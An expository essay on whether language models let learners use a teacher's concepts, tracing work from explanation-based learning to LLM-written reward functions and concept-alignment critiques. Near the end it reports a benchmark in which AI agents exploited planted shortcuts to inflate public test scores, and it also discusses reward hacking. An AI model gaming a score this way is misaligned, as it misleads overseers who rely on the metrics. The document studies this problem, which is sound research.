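# Do language models close the gap between a teacher's concepts and a learner's representations?

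## Explanations, concepts and what a learner can use

Learning from explanations is a family of machine learning methods in which a person (the teacher) tells a program (the learner) why a case belongs to a category, instead of only labelling it. A label for a yes-or-no category carries one bit of information. An explanation such as "you can put the box there, the table isn't fragile" carries much more, because it identifies the feature that matters. But the teacher chooses the words, and the learner can use only what it can compute from its data. If that data lists the volume, density and colour of each object, it has no column for fragility. Someone has to *operationalize* the concept, which means turning the word into a test on the columns that do exist.

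Researchers worked on this problem decades before language models, and their programs were small enough that every step is open to inspection.

### The SAFE-TO-STACK example

Many learning programs of the early 1980s generalized by searching a large number of examples for common features. In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) describe a method that needs only one example, because the learner uses its existing knowledge of the subject to prove that the example belongs to the category. Their first illustration is a program that must learn when it is safe to stack one object on another.

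The program starts with a *goal concept*, the category to learn, which has a definition in the teacher's vocabulary:

SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y) if and only if NOT FRAGILE(y) or LIGHTER(x, y)

So x may go on y if y is not fragile, or if x is the lighter of the two. FRAGILE and LIGHTER are predicates, properties or relations that hold or fail to hold of particular objects. The program also has a *training example*: a red box with volume 1 and density 0.1 stands on a blue end table. And it has a *domain theory*, the learner's stock of rules and facts about the world, which in this case is tiny:

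- An object with volume v and density d has weight v × d.
- If x weighs less than y, then x is LIGHTER than y.
- An end table weighs 5 by default.
- 0.1 is less than 5.

The last input is the *operationality criterion*, which restricts the form of the answer. The program must state what it learns in predicates that the learner can evaluate, such as VOLUME, COLOR or LESS. Mitchell and colleagues remark that without this restriction there would be nothing to learn, since the program could return the definition it began with. They adapted the idea from earlier work by Jack Mostow, who called a procedure operational relative to a given agent and task. The word "fragile" is usable for a furniture remover, who can judge it by looking and lifting, but not yet for the stacking program, which can't.

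The proof goes as follows. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1, so it weighs 0.1. The end table weighs 5 by default. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table, and one half of the definition is enough to make the stack safe. The program then works backwards through the proof and asks of each rule what would have to hold, in general, for the same step to go through. Out comes a new rule:

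VOLUME(x, v) and DENSITY(x, d) and v × d < 5 and y is an END TABLE → SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y)

The colours no longer appear because the proof never used them. The product of volume and density now appears, although the training example doesn't list it.

The rule is narrower than the concept it came from. It covers stacks on end tables but not on desks, because the proof was about an end table. Any error in the theory also carries over to the rule. If a flimsy end table weighs 3, the theory still assigns it a weight of 5, so a box of weight 4 would count as safe to stack on it. Mitchell and colleagues recognized this weakness, noting that the theory can yield two different weights for an end table whose volume and density are given.

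DeJong and Mooney (1986) objected in *Explanation-Based Learning* that the framework did not adequately capture parts of the systems their group was building at Illinois. Meanwhile, Richard Keller, one of the framework's inventors, was building a program that treated operationality as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no criterion. The program could use a definition that only approximated the goal concept if this improved performance on the task.

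### A word the learner does not have

The proof about the box used LIGHTER and not FRAGILE. This was lucky, because the rules Mitchell and colleagues print contain no definition of FRAGILE, although they write that the domain theory includes one.

Suppose the teacher puts a toolbox of weight 20 on the same end table and explains that this is fine because the table is not fragile. The toolbox is heavier than the table, so the proof through LIGHTER fails. The only other way to prove SAFE-TO-STACK requires NOT FRAGILE(table), and the theory has no rule for inferring whether something is fragile. The program therefore produces no rule for toolboxes, and the teacher can see which predicate stopped the proof.

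Mitchell and colleagues call this the incomplete theory problem and treat it as a serious limit. They write that for most real-world learning tasks, it is unrealistic to assume that the learner begins with a theory strong enough to prove what it needs. Even for stacking, a realistic theory might be extremely complex or unknown.

A failed explanation can show a learner what knowledge is missing, and *Learning by Failing to Explain* (Hall, 1988) builds a method on this. Hall observed that a student who can say "I don't understand step five" is better off than one who can say only that they don't understand the proof. His program analysed digital circuits. Given an adder of a familiar design with one unfamiliar component, it derived as much of the circuit as its rules allowed and proposed the remainder as a new rule. The program had to invent a name for each new component, and Hall noted that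 the teacher would not share that name, but he did not solve this problem.

A *parse failure* occurs when a learner cannot turn an explanation into anything usable and reports that it cannot. The term best fits programs that read sentences, but it also covers the stalled proof about the toolbox, because there too the program has nothing to act on and the teacher finds out.

### Definitions and extensions

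Suppose the teacher now repairs the theory by adding a rule for FRAGILE. A dictionary definition of the word is not enough to determine whether the repair works.

A dictionary might define "fragile" as "easily broken". The *extension* of the word is the set of things to which a person or program applies it, which might include a wine glass, a dried flower and possibly a phone, but not an anvil. Two people can give the same definition and still sort a shelf of objects differently, because they can disagree about what counts as "easily". Different definitions can also pick out exactly the same things. Agreement on the definition is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the extension, which determines where someone puts the toolbox.

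A second example from Mitchell and colleagues, taken from work by Patrick Winston's group, shows that a concept's definition can cover an object that the learner's rule misses. The goal concept CUP is defined functionally, as something liftable, stable and open at the top. A vision system cannot detect liftability, so the program derives a structural rule from one particular cup. Under this rule, a cup has a flat bottom, a hollow that points upward, a handle and little weight. The rule does not cover a styrofoam cup, which has no handle but satisfies the functional definition as most people would read it.

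In this case the loss is modest, because the rule is meant to give only sufficient conditions. A rule for FRAGILE can do more damage. *Analytical Learning*, a set of Seoul National University lecture slides that teaches the stacking example, supplies a single rule, that an object is fragile if its material is glass. The teacher would agree with the results for the wooden end table in the slides, which comes out as not fragile, and for a glass shelf, which comes out as fragile. But the theory gives no reason to call a porcelain bowl fragile, and a program that therefore treats the bowl as not fragile will approve stacking the toolbox on top of it.

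This is *hidden misgeneralization*. Suppose T is the set of cases the teacher would call fragile, L is the set the learner's test picks out, and C is the set of cases anyone has checked. The misgeneralization is hidden when T and L agree on every case in C, disagree on some case outside C, and no error message appears. More checking helps only if it reaches cases where T and L differ, and the teacher usually doesn't know which those are.

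Symbolic programs often failed openly, but they could also fail silently, so the two failures never divided neatly between old programs and new ones. In *safe to stack*, Aha (1987) wrote the example in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. His program contains the rule that x is safe to stack on y if not(fragile(y)), but no rule or fact about what is fragile. Prolog's "not" succeeds whenever the program fails to prove the statement being negated. Some Prolog systems stop with an error when they meet a predicate that has no rules at all. Others treat it as false, so every object counts as non-fragile and every stack as safe, even a toolbox on a crystal vase. On those systems, the same gap in the theory that halted the proof in the previous section goes unreported. Whether a symbolic program failed openly depended on how the programmer chose to treat the absence of a proof.

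### From sentences to labelling functions

The programs of the 1980s took their input as logical formulas, but three decades later researchers were letting teachers write ordinary sentences. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) asked annotators to label sentences and explain each label. One of the three tasks was to decide whether a news sentence suggests that two named people are married, and a typical reason was that the phrase "her husband" is within three words of the second person's name. The other two, from biomedicine, were to decide whether a chemical causes a disease and whether a kinase (a type of enzyme) acts on a protein.

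A semantic parser, a program that translates sentences into formal expressions, turned each reason into *labelling functions*, which take any sentence from the collection and return 1 for yes, −1 for no, or 0 to abstain. The parser was not trained. It used 200 rule templates to turn words into symbols and combine those into larger symbols until it had a reading of the whole explanation. Its vocabulary covered logical connectives, comparisons, positions and distances in the text, capital letters, and tags for persons and places. A user could add a concept, such as "a spouse word", by defining it as a list of words.

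The parser could skip words it did not recognize and parse the rest. Hancock and colleagues wanted this so that a typo would not ruin a good explanation. But the parser could also drop part of what the teacher said and still produce a working function. For example, if an annotator wrote that the *affectionate* phrase "her husband" is close to the second name, the parser could skip "affectionate" and return the same function as it would without that word.

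The parser also returned every reading it could find, and most were wrong. Two kinds of filter followed. One threw out any function that gave the wrong answer on the very sentence the annotator had been explaining. If "right before" had turned into "to the right of", for instance, the function would usually fail on its own example. The other threw out functions that gave the same label to everything or duplicated another function. From 30 explanations per task, Hancock and colleagues obtained these counts:

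| Task | Functions before filtering | Share correct | Functions after filtering | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 156 | 10% | 19 | 84% |
| Chemical and disease | 102 | 23% | 28 | 89% |
| Protein and kinase | 122 | 14% | 20 | 85% |

The surviving functions then labelled thousands of unlabelled sentences. A statistical model combined their labels, giving less weight to functions that often disagreed with the others, and the combined labels were used to train an ordinary classifier. On the marriage task, 30 explanations gave an F1 score of 50.1. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are right.) Conventional training scored 41.8 with 3,000 labels and 55.0 with 10,000, so it needed a number between those to match the explanations. Collecting the 30 explanations took about as long as collecting 60 labels.

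Wrong parses did surprisingly little harm. Averaged over the three tasks, the classifier scored 46.6 with the simple parser and 46.8 with a perfect parser that the researchers simulated by hand. Without the filters it scored 31.2. Changing one element of a correct function made it more accurate 57% of the time. For example, one annotator wrote that "husband" occurs right before the first person. The function that matched this explanation was right 13.6% of the time, while one that looked before the second person was right 66.2% of the time.

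Misreading the teacher still matters. In the marriage task, the answer key consisted of crowd workers' labels and was independent of the explanations, so a function that departed from the annotator's words could still score well. But if a teacher explains what "tidy" means because tidiness is the goal, there is no separate answer key. The faithful reading is then right by definition, and a filter that tests each function against a single example can't distinguish it from similar ones.

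Of the explanations that yielded no correct function, Hancock and colleagues attribute 4% to concepts the parser did not support, such as "the subject of the sentence", and 2% to annotators' mistakes. The rest were paraphrases that the parser did not recognize, such as "the order of appearance is X, Y" where it expected "X comes before Y". These figures probably understate the problem of missing concepts, because the teachers were already working largely with concepts the parser supported. The annotators had the list of supported predicates, with examples, and the researchers had based the grammar on 500 earlier explanations of the marriage task. For the chemical task, someone had translated existing Python functions into English. An annotator with that list has little reason to use an unsupported concept, such as two people seeming devoted to each other.

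### A test for every word

Language models have since replaced the parser. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) used text-to-text transformers, neural networks that map one text to another, to produce labelling functions from explanations. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) used code-generating models to write the functions and reported promising results against human-designed ones on WRENCH, a standard benchmark for this kind of labelling. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026), a model writes labelling rules as small programs from a description of the task, such as sorting news items into sections. In other systems, a model writes reward code, the program that scores an agent's behaviour during training.

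A language model can handle the paraphrases that defeated the rule-based parser. It can also write a function for a concept missing from the learner's data, but the function must rely on stand-ins, as the one-line rule about glass did. For example, a table might list objects' materials, weights and thicknesses but have no column for fragility. If asked for a function that decides whether an object is fragile, the model might test for glass and ceramic and set a limit on thickness. The code will run, but the model has chosen the stand-ins without the teacher, even though it would give a definition of fragility that few teachers could fault if asked for one.

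The toolbox proof stopped at a word the learner lacked, and the teacher learned something from that. A language model will always supply some test for "fragile", so a proof that uses one would not stop in this way, even though the model's test may differ from the teacher's.

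## The view that language models let a learner use human concepts

On one view, language models have largely solved the problem of teachers using words that a learner lacks. A model has processed "fragile" in many sentences and can write a test for whether something is fragile. A learner that acts on this test is using the teacher's concept, or something close enough to it.

The best-developed evidence for this view comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a simulated robot tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. A reward function computes the score, and people find these functions hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their own rewards were suboptimal. If a language model can write the function from a sentence,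 someone who cannot program can set the agent's goal.

### The argument

The argument's premise is that models learn human concepts from the text people write. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) write in *Reward Design with Language Models* that the scale of the training data allows models to capture "meaningful commonsense priors about human behavior". One of their examples is a new employee who wants an agent to negotiate a salary in a "versatile" style. Versatility is hard to define with a formula, but people use the word, and a model trained on their text may recognize versatility from an example or two. How well models agree with human annotators is also relevant to this premise.

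The next premise is that a model can turn nearly any description into a test that the learner can compute. Systems that write labelling functions from task descriptions, the latest from 2026, also rely on this. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect it to work for robots. People describe outcomes, such as a robot standing up, rather than the torque on its hip motor, and reward functions describe outcomes too. Translating a sentence into a reward should therefore be easier than translating it into motor commands, which rarely appear in the text that models learn from.

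It must also be true that an agent trained on the test does what the teacher asked. Most of the published experiments concern this empirical claim.

Finally, further feedback in words has to fix whatever is still wrong. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) expect first attempts to fall short because people seldom state their full intent at once. Someone who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door. After seeing the robot pull the edge, they can say "use the door handles", and the model rewrites the code.

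If all this holds, it matters little whether the model really has the concept, because the teacher can talk normally, watch the result, correct it, and end up with an agent that behaves as if it shared the teacher's concept.

### From a sentence to a stacked cube

In one Text2Reward task, which loosely resembles SAFE-TO-STACK, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to put cube A on top of cube B. The language model is the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

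The process begins with a description of the task: the robot must pick up cube A and place it on cube B, and the task ends when A rests stably on B and the gripper has let go.

Along with the description, the model receives the *environment interface*, a summary of the simulator's variables and functions that an expert has written as Python classes. For each cube, it lists position, orientation and velocity. For the robot, it lists properties such as the gripper's position and how far it is open. It also includes two functions relevant to this task: `check_grasp` returns whether the gripper holds a given object, and `check_static` returns whether an object is at rest. The prompt also includes a list of the usual components of a reward for such tasks and advice to reward each stage separately. In the "few-shot" version, but not the "zero-shot" one, the model also gets one worked example, consisting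 of the instruction and verified code for a similar task.

GPT-4 then writes the reward code. Its first attempt begins with a test for success, which has three conditions:

- The centre of cube A is within 2.5 cm of the point where it would sit on cube B.
- `check_static` returns true for cube A.
- `check_grasp` returns false for cube A.

When all three hold, the robot earns 5 points. Otherwise it earns partial credit for getting closer, which researchers call *shaping*. It gets 1 − tanh(5d) points for approaching cube A, where d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube. That is 1 point at zero distance and about 0.54 at 10 cm. Grasping the cube earns 1 more point, and carrying it towards its place on cube B earns up to 1 more by the same formula. Shaping isn't part of the goal, but without it the robot would have nothing to learn from, because it starts with random movements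 and these would almost never stack a cube.

Next, a Python interpreter runs the code. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again until the code runs. Xie and colleagues examined 100 zero-shot functions that had not gone through this loop and found that 87 ran without error, 6 used an attribute from a different class, 3 used attributes that did not exist, and 4 had other faults. The loop reduced the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero.

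This check changes what happens to a parse failure. Suppose the teacher's description mentioned fragility and the model wrote `cubeB.fragility`. The interpreter would report to the model that cube B has no such attribute, much the same problem that stopped the proof about the toolbox. The model would then replace the line with code that runs, and the teacher would not learn about the error.

Once the code runs, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot in simulation, and the teacher watches a video of the result. The first robot put cube A on cube B but never let go, so the teacher said that it should release cube A after stacking it. GPT-4 revised the code to give 5 points for a cube at rest in the right place and another 5 for letting go, and to subtract 3 for holding on. The next robot succeeded only some of the time. The teacher then asked for a "denser reward", and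 GPT-4 added more partial credit. Over these two rounds, the success rate rose from zero to almost 100% when the process started from few-shot code, but improved less when it started from zero-shot code.

This supports the premise about feedback less than it seems to. The first version of the code already defined success as the description did, including the release. The weakness was in the reward shaping. A robot earned about 3 points per step for holding the cube in exactly the right place, but at most 1 after a clumsy release. So the feedback fixed a training problem, not a misunderstood concept. The researchers also acted as the teacher themselves, and an outsider would not think to ask for a "denser reward".

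Their other example is closer to clarifying what an instruction means. They told the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to lie down, but didn't specify which way up its torso should be. The user said in a sentence that the first result was not what they wanted, and the next version corrected the problem.

### Less and less written by hand

Reward systems differ in how much of the translation people do in advance, and newer ones tend to leave more of it to the model.

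Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3 to judge outcomes instead of writing reward code for the goal. After each episode, a hand-written converter turned the outcome into text. GPT-3 then answered whether the outcome met the user's objective, and another converter turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. The user might want to reject any offer below 30% of the sum. The prompt contained either ten labelled examples or one example with a short explanation, but did not state the rule itself. With one explained example, GPT-3 labelled new offers with high accuracy. Without the explanation, accuracy fell by 32% on average.

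This is good evidence that explanations help, but the concept was only a threshold on a percentage or a sum of money. In a pilot study, ten users also rated an agent trained on their own objective as better aligned with it than an agent trained on a different one. The stated objective evidently brought the agent closer to what the user wanted, but the comparison can't establish whether the two would agree on borderline cases.

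Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 set the parameters of a reward that engineers had largely designed. GPT-4 first filled in the numbers and choices in a template describing the robot's movement, then turned the completed template into calls to a fixed set of reward terms. Each term measures how far a quantity is from its target. For example, the term for the height h of the robot's body is h − ψ, where ψ is the desired height. The total reward is minus the weighted sum of the sizes of these deviations, so it is highest when every quantity is on target. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm and hand, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills. Some instructions were indirect, such as telling the robot to face the sunrise, but an instruction could work only if GPT-4 could express it with the available terms,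 much as the annotators' explanations had to fit the predicates of the rule-based parser.

Text2Reward dropped the fixed set of terms and let GPT-4 write any code that used the interface. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, robots trained on GPT-4's reward code learned about as well as, or better than, robots trained on expert-tuned code. GPT-4 also wrote rewards for six movements, such as a back flip, that had no expert code. The researchers judged these movements from videos and counted 94% to 100% of trials as successful.

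Ma and colleagues replaced the prepared interface with the simulator's own source code, or the parts of it that show the variables. In their system, Eureka, GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions, and the system trains a robot with each one. Eureka then picks the best candidate using a *fitness function*, a score that comes with the benchmark. GPT-4 receives that candidate with a log of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 more. Each search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five searches. Without the logs, the average score on one group of tasks was 28.6% lower.

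Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. In their breakdown, Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all 9 tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. That total of 24 out of 29 is 83%, so the reported figure appears to include ties.

Researchers continued to develop such frameworks, for example in *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025). Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to remove the hand-written fitness function. In their system, LEARN-Opt, the user describes the machine and the goal in prose. Language models write both the reward code and the metrics for comparing candidates, and the system chooses the winner by a vote among three of these metrics. Unit tests check only that the reward code runs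 and that its output has the right shape and type, so a function that rewarded a robot for dropping the cube would pass.

The main experiments used gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, and ran the system ten times per task. The table compares the results with those of the reward functions that came with the simulator:

| Task and measure | Simulator's reward | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run |
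|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (squared error of angle, lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0056 | 0.0034 |
| Hover at a point (distance, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant runs forward (speed) | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid runs forward (speed) | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Open a cabinet (share of steps with it open) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average run did worse than the simulator's reward on every task, while the best run did better on four of the five. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Cardenoso and Caarls judged which run was best by metrics they wrote themselves. A user without such a metric would have ten reward functions and no equally reliable way to choose among them.

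### Who defined success?

These results show that language models can write reward code that trains robots well. Whether the results also show that the models share the teacher's concepts depends partly on what the scores measure.

In Ma and colleagues' formal definition of the problem, the system is given a string l that describes the task and must find reward code R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the behaviour that results from training on R and F is the fitness function. F does not depend on l, so a search that keeps the code whose resulting behaviour scores highest on F can succeed even if the model misinterprets the description.

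Some of the benchmark's task descriptions are easy to misread. DoorCloseInward is described as opening a closed door, and DoorOpenInward as closing an open one. Whether the name or the description is right in each case, the fitness function favours code that produces the behaviour it scores, so nobody has to work out what the description meant.

The fitness function also only approximates the meaning of the word. In one task, a pair of robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The attempt counts as a success if the kettle's spout is within a distance of 0.05 of the bucket, so an upright kettle in the right place would pass without pouring anything. A perfect score would show that the robot meets the benchmark designers' test for pouring, which most people would not accept as a definition.

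In three of the seven instructions that Text2Reward takes from one benchmark, the task is finished when the "qpos" (the simulator's name for the position of a joint) of a door, drawer or faucet handle exceeds a target. Whoever wrote these instructions had already turned "open" into a test before GPT-4 was given them. The ten instructions from the other benchmark, such as "Open a drawer by its handle", are closer to ordinary speech and are better evidence for the view.

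Even with a good measure of success, the score depends only on the states that the trained robot reaches, so the reward code might misjudge many others without affecting the score. One task asks a robot to push a chair to a target without letting it fall over. The expert's code treats the chair as standing if it tilts by less than 36 degrees. GPT-4's few-shot code gives a bonus for tilts of up to 18 degrees and applies a special deduction only above 72. At 50 degrees, the chair is no longer standing under the expert's code, but GPT-4's code doesn't apply the deduction. Robots trained on the few-shot code still solved the task reliably.

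The back flip is a stranger case. GPT-4's code for the Hopper, a one-legged robot, rewards the absolute rotation speed of the foot joint, which is the same whether the joint turns forwards or backwards. The other terms concern posture and speed of travel. The researchers nevertheless counted all 100 trials as successful back flips, so something other than the term for flipping must have determined the direction. Researchers would have to audit failed reward code to find out how often such a mismatch between a word and the code meant to express it does harm.

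Unusual reward code can still be good code. Ma and colleagues found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively while producing much better performance. Very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour because much of a reward function is shaping, so comparing generated code with expert code can't show whether the model has the concept.

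### Concepts in the environment interface

In the stacking task, two of the three conditions for success were calls to functions that people had written. GPT-4 had to connect "isn't grasped" in the description with `check_grasp` in the interface, not work out what it means to hold a cube. People had already decided what counts as grasped, and the function includes a setting for the maximum angle at which a grip counts. The default is 85 degrees, while the expert's code for lifting a cube uses 30.

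GPT-4 wrote the position test itself, using the size of the cubes and the location of cube B. But Mitchell and colleagues' program could also have reasoned about stacking if an engineer had given it working predicates for "grasped" and "static".

When Eureka started from a human-written reward, it improved on that reward even if it was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into rewards. If so, much of the model's contribution is skill in reward design, while many of the concepts come from the people who chose and named the variables.

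The cabinet task in Cardenoso and Caarls's experiments comes closest to testing how much the interface matters. The stated goal was "Open the cabinet door". Eureka, working from source code, averaged 0.07, and its best run reached 0.26. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute this to a gap between the goal and the information in the source code. LEARN-Opt averaged 0.15, and its best run reached 0.52. In its description of the system, the drawer, also called the door, counts as open when its joint position is greater than 0.35. Cardenoso and Caarls used the same threshold to score the results.

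The two systems differ in other ways, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. But access to a human-written metric doesn't explain the gap, because Eureka had one. When Cardenoso and Caarls gave LEARN-Opt the metric too, its average score (0.16) and best score (0.54) hardly changed.

### A word with no variable

Some words have no variable of their own, but a model can compute what they describe from other variables. The interface for the chair task has no variable called "fallen", so GPT-4 took the chair's orientation, found the direction of its vertical axis and computed how far that axis leaned from true vertical. The expert's code does the same calculation, and GPT-4 produced it even without a worked example. This is strong evidence that models can turn a word into a measurement, not just match it to a variable name. A model might be able to handle a word like "gently" in a similar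 way, since the interface lists velocities.

"Fragile" is harder to express because the stacking interface contains no information about material or strength. A glass cube and a steel cube can have the same size, position and velocity, so if the teacher asks the robot not to stack anything on a fragile cube, the model cannot write a correct test. It could leave the condition out or use a proxy. It could not add a variable for fragility under Eureka's prompt, which says, "Under no circumstance can you introduce new input variables." The printed prompts for Eureka and Text2Reward also do not invite the model to reply that a word has no counterpart in the data.

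Xie and colleagues acknowledge that symbols may not capture every aspect of a reward, and that their method assumes other components have already handled perception. The 23 simulated tasks in Text2Reward and the five in LEARN-Opt use only concepts that the available variables can express, so the success rates don't show whether these methods work when a task depends on a concept outside those variables.

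### The defenders' reply

A defender of the view can accept most of these points. Human experts write rewards from the same variables, and calling `check_grasp` doesn't show that an expert lacks the concept of grasping. Every learner needs someone to connect it to its sensors. The teacher's vocabulary is much larger than any list of variables, but the calculation for the leaning chair shows that a model can cover some of the difference. The result doesn't have to be perfect, and Keller's program already allowed approximate definitions.

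Defenders can also point to evidence that does not depend on a benchmark's definition of success. Ma and colleagues concede that a fitness function may not match what people want, so they tried replacing it with written feedback. They used this feedback to teach a simulated humanoid to run, then showed videos to 20 people unfamiliar with the work. A large majority preferred this robot to one trained on Eureka's original best reward. It ran somewhat more slowly, but its gait was steadier and looked safer. The original measure rewarded only speed, and the written feedback added something people cared about. This supports the premise about feedback better than the stacked cube does.

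A system doesn't have to use reward code, which may lack variables for some concepts. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, GPT-3 judged text instead, although a hand-written converter determined what the text contained. Cardenoso and Caarls describe an approach by Rocamonde and colleagues in which a vision-language model, which relates images to text, scores how well an image of the scene matches a description of the goal. An engineer then doesn't have to define a variable for fragility. But the model would still need an image that shows the difference between fragile and sturdy objects, and toughened glass looks much like ordinary glass.

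Newer models should also write better code than GPT-4 did in 2023. Eureka's results suggest this, since its performance dropped when Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. But better code does not add information that is missing from the data.

Feedback can correct only what the teacher notices. A short video showed everything that mattered about the humanoid's gait. But if a robot stacks boxes correctly on wooden tables and glass shelves, the teacher has no reason to mention porcelain bowls, so a misgeneralization about them would go unnoticed.

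## The view that shared words hide different concepts

Critics of the optimistic view begin with mistakes that feedback doesn't correct. They argue that a model can use the same word as the teacher but apply it to different cases.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people cannot give AI systems human values until the systems share the concepts in which people express those values. It compares this to a conversation between an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist. Both use the word "motion", but Aristotelian physics explains changes of quality and Newtonian physics explains the mechanics of projectiles, so the two would misunderstand each other. Rane and colleagues think ChatGPT's good English does not show that it means what people mean by the same words.

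### The premises

The argument needs five premises:

- The teacher and the learner use the same word.
- They apply it alike in every case that anyone checks.
- They apply it differently in some other cases.
- Nothing reports the difference.
- Training or deployment takes the learner to those other cases.

If all of these conditions hold, the learner will eventually do something the teacher meant to rule out, and the teacher will have no warning.

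A teacher and a model can easily share a word, since the model will use whatever word the teacher chooses. The teacher can also confirm that they agree on the cases checked. Whether they apply the word differently in other cases, and whether the model ever encounters those cases, are empirical questions whose answers can vary with the word, the model and the task. The lack of any warning about a mismatch is partly a design choice. An engineer could ask a model to flag words that its data cannot express, but only a test would show how reliably it did so.

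Rane and colleagues also offer a philosophical reason to expect differences. In a thought experiment by W. V. O. Quine, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and nothing in the speaker's behaviour can settle which. This proves less about robots than it seems to, because if two meanings fit everything a speaker could ever do, a robot would behave the same way with either. The practical danger comes from meanings that fit all the cases so far but differ on a later one, and we would need evidence that a particular model has learned such a meaning.

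Image classifiers provide some evidence for this view. Rane and colleagues cite one that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes models that learned to detect pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognizing which hospitals had high rates of the disease, and that did much worse on unfamiliar scans. But these classifiers learned from labelled images, whereas a language model has also processed a great deal of text about wolves and pneumonia. The cases show that a model can attach a label to something other than what its teacher meant, but they don't show how often this happens in language models.

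*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) applies the view to generative AI. In a hypothetical example, someone asks for a poster that is "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person has less text and bolder shapes in mind, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both interpretations fit the request, and the system doesn't state its own. The paper offers a framework and illustrations but no measurements. The poster is a mild case because the person can see the result and object, even if they struggle to work out which part of the request the system interpreted differently. When a robot stacks hundreds of boxes, there may be nobody watching to notice a mistake.

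### What a parse failure told the teacher

The teacher learned which word was missing when the proof about the toolbox stalled. The teacher learns much less from a fluent reply, because a model produces one whether or not its concept matches the teacher's.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let M mean that the learner's extension matches the teacher's, and F that the learner replies fluently with code that runs. Then:

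P(M | F) / P(not M | F) = [P(F | M) / P(F | not M)] × [P(M) / P(not M)]

The left side is the odds of a match after the reply, and the last term is the odds before it. Suppose a model replies fluently 99% of the time when its concept matches the teacher's and 98% of the time when it doesn't. The middle term is then about 1.01, so a fluent reply should barely change the teacher's mind.

Some failures of language models seem to have become harder to notice. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several model families and found that early models often avoided questions, while larger models with more training to follow instructions more often gave plausible but wrong answers.

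### An invented example in two rooms

Suppose a model writes code that treats an object as fragile if it is made of glass or ceramic.

In a kitchen, the code matches the teacher's judgment on 97 of 100 objects. The exceptions are an egg, a meringue and a thick glass chopping board that the teacher considers sturdy. If the teacher checks 20 objects at random, there is a 51% chance that the sample will include none of these three.

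The robot then moves to an electronics workshop, where the teacher would call 35 of 100 objects fragile. The code catches only 5 of these, because laptops, bare circuit boards and hard drives are not made of glass or ceramic:

| | Code: fragile | Code: not fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher: fragile | 5 | 30 |
| Teacher: not fragile | 0 | 65 |

The code and the teacher classify 5 + 65 = 70 objects the same way. The robot's reward code gives points for stacking on flat surfaces and deducts points only if the surface belongs to an object the code labels fragile. After training, the robot picks 40 flat objects, including 28 fragile ones that the code does not label as fragile. The teacher would forbid 70% of the robot's stacks, but the robot gets a perfect score because the code deducts nothing.

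The agreement rate counts every object in the room once, but the robot prefers flat surfaces. If it picked at random from the 95 objects the code allows, about 32% of its stacks would be forbidden, because 30 of those objects are fragile ones the code misses. In this workshop, flat objects tend to be fragile. Of the 30 missed objects, 28 are flat (93%), compared with 12 of the 65 sturdy ones (18%), which are mostly things like drills and reels of cable. If the robot picked only flat objects, 28 of 40 stacks, or 70%, would be forbidden.

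Selection can also reduce the harm. A robot rewarded for stacking on heavy objects would choose bench vices and workbenches, and the same faulty test would rarely matter. The danger depends on whether the cases the test gets wrong tend to have the features that earn reward, which an agreement rate does not measure.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in AI agents that build prediction models. The agents tried to improve their score on a public test set, where the researchers had planted shortcuts. In one task, the records came from recurring sources, such as individual users, so an agent could look up a source's average in the training data instead of learning a general rule. The hidden test set contained only new sources, which made the lookup useless.

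Across seven agents and three tasks, AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting a shortcut. In the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 in those runs and 0.012 in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. But it shows that a score can track what its designers care about for ordinary solutions but not for those an optimizer finds.

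### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

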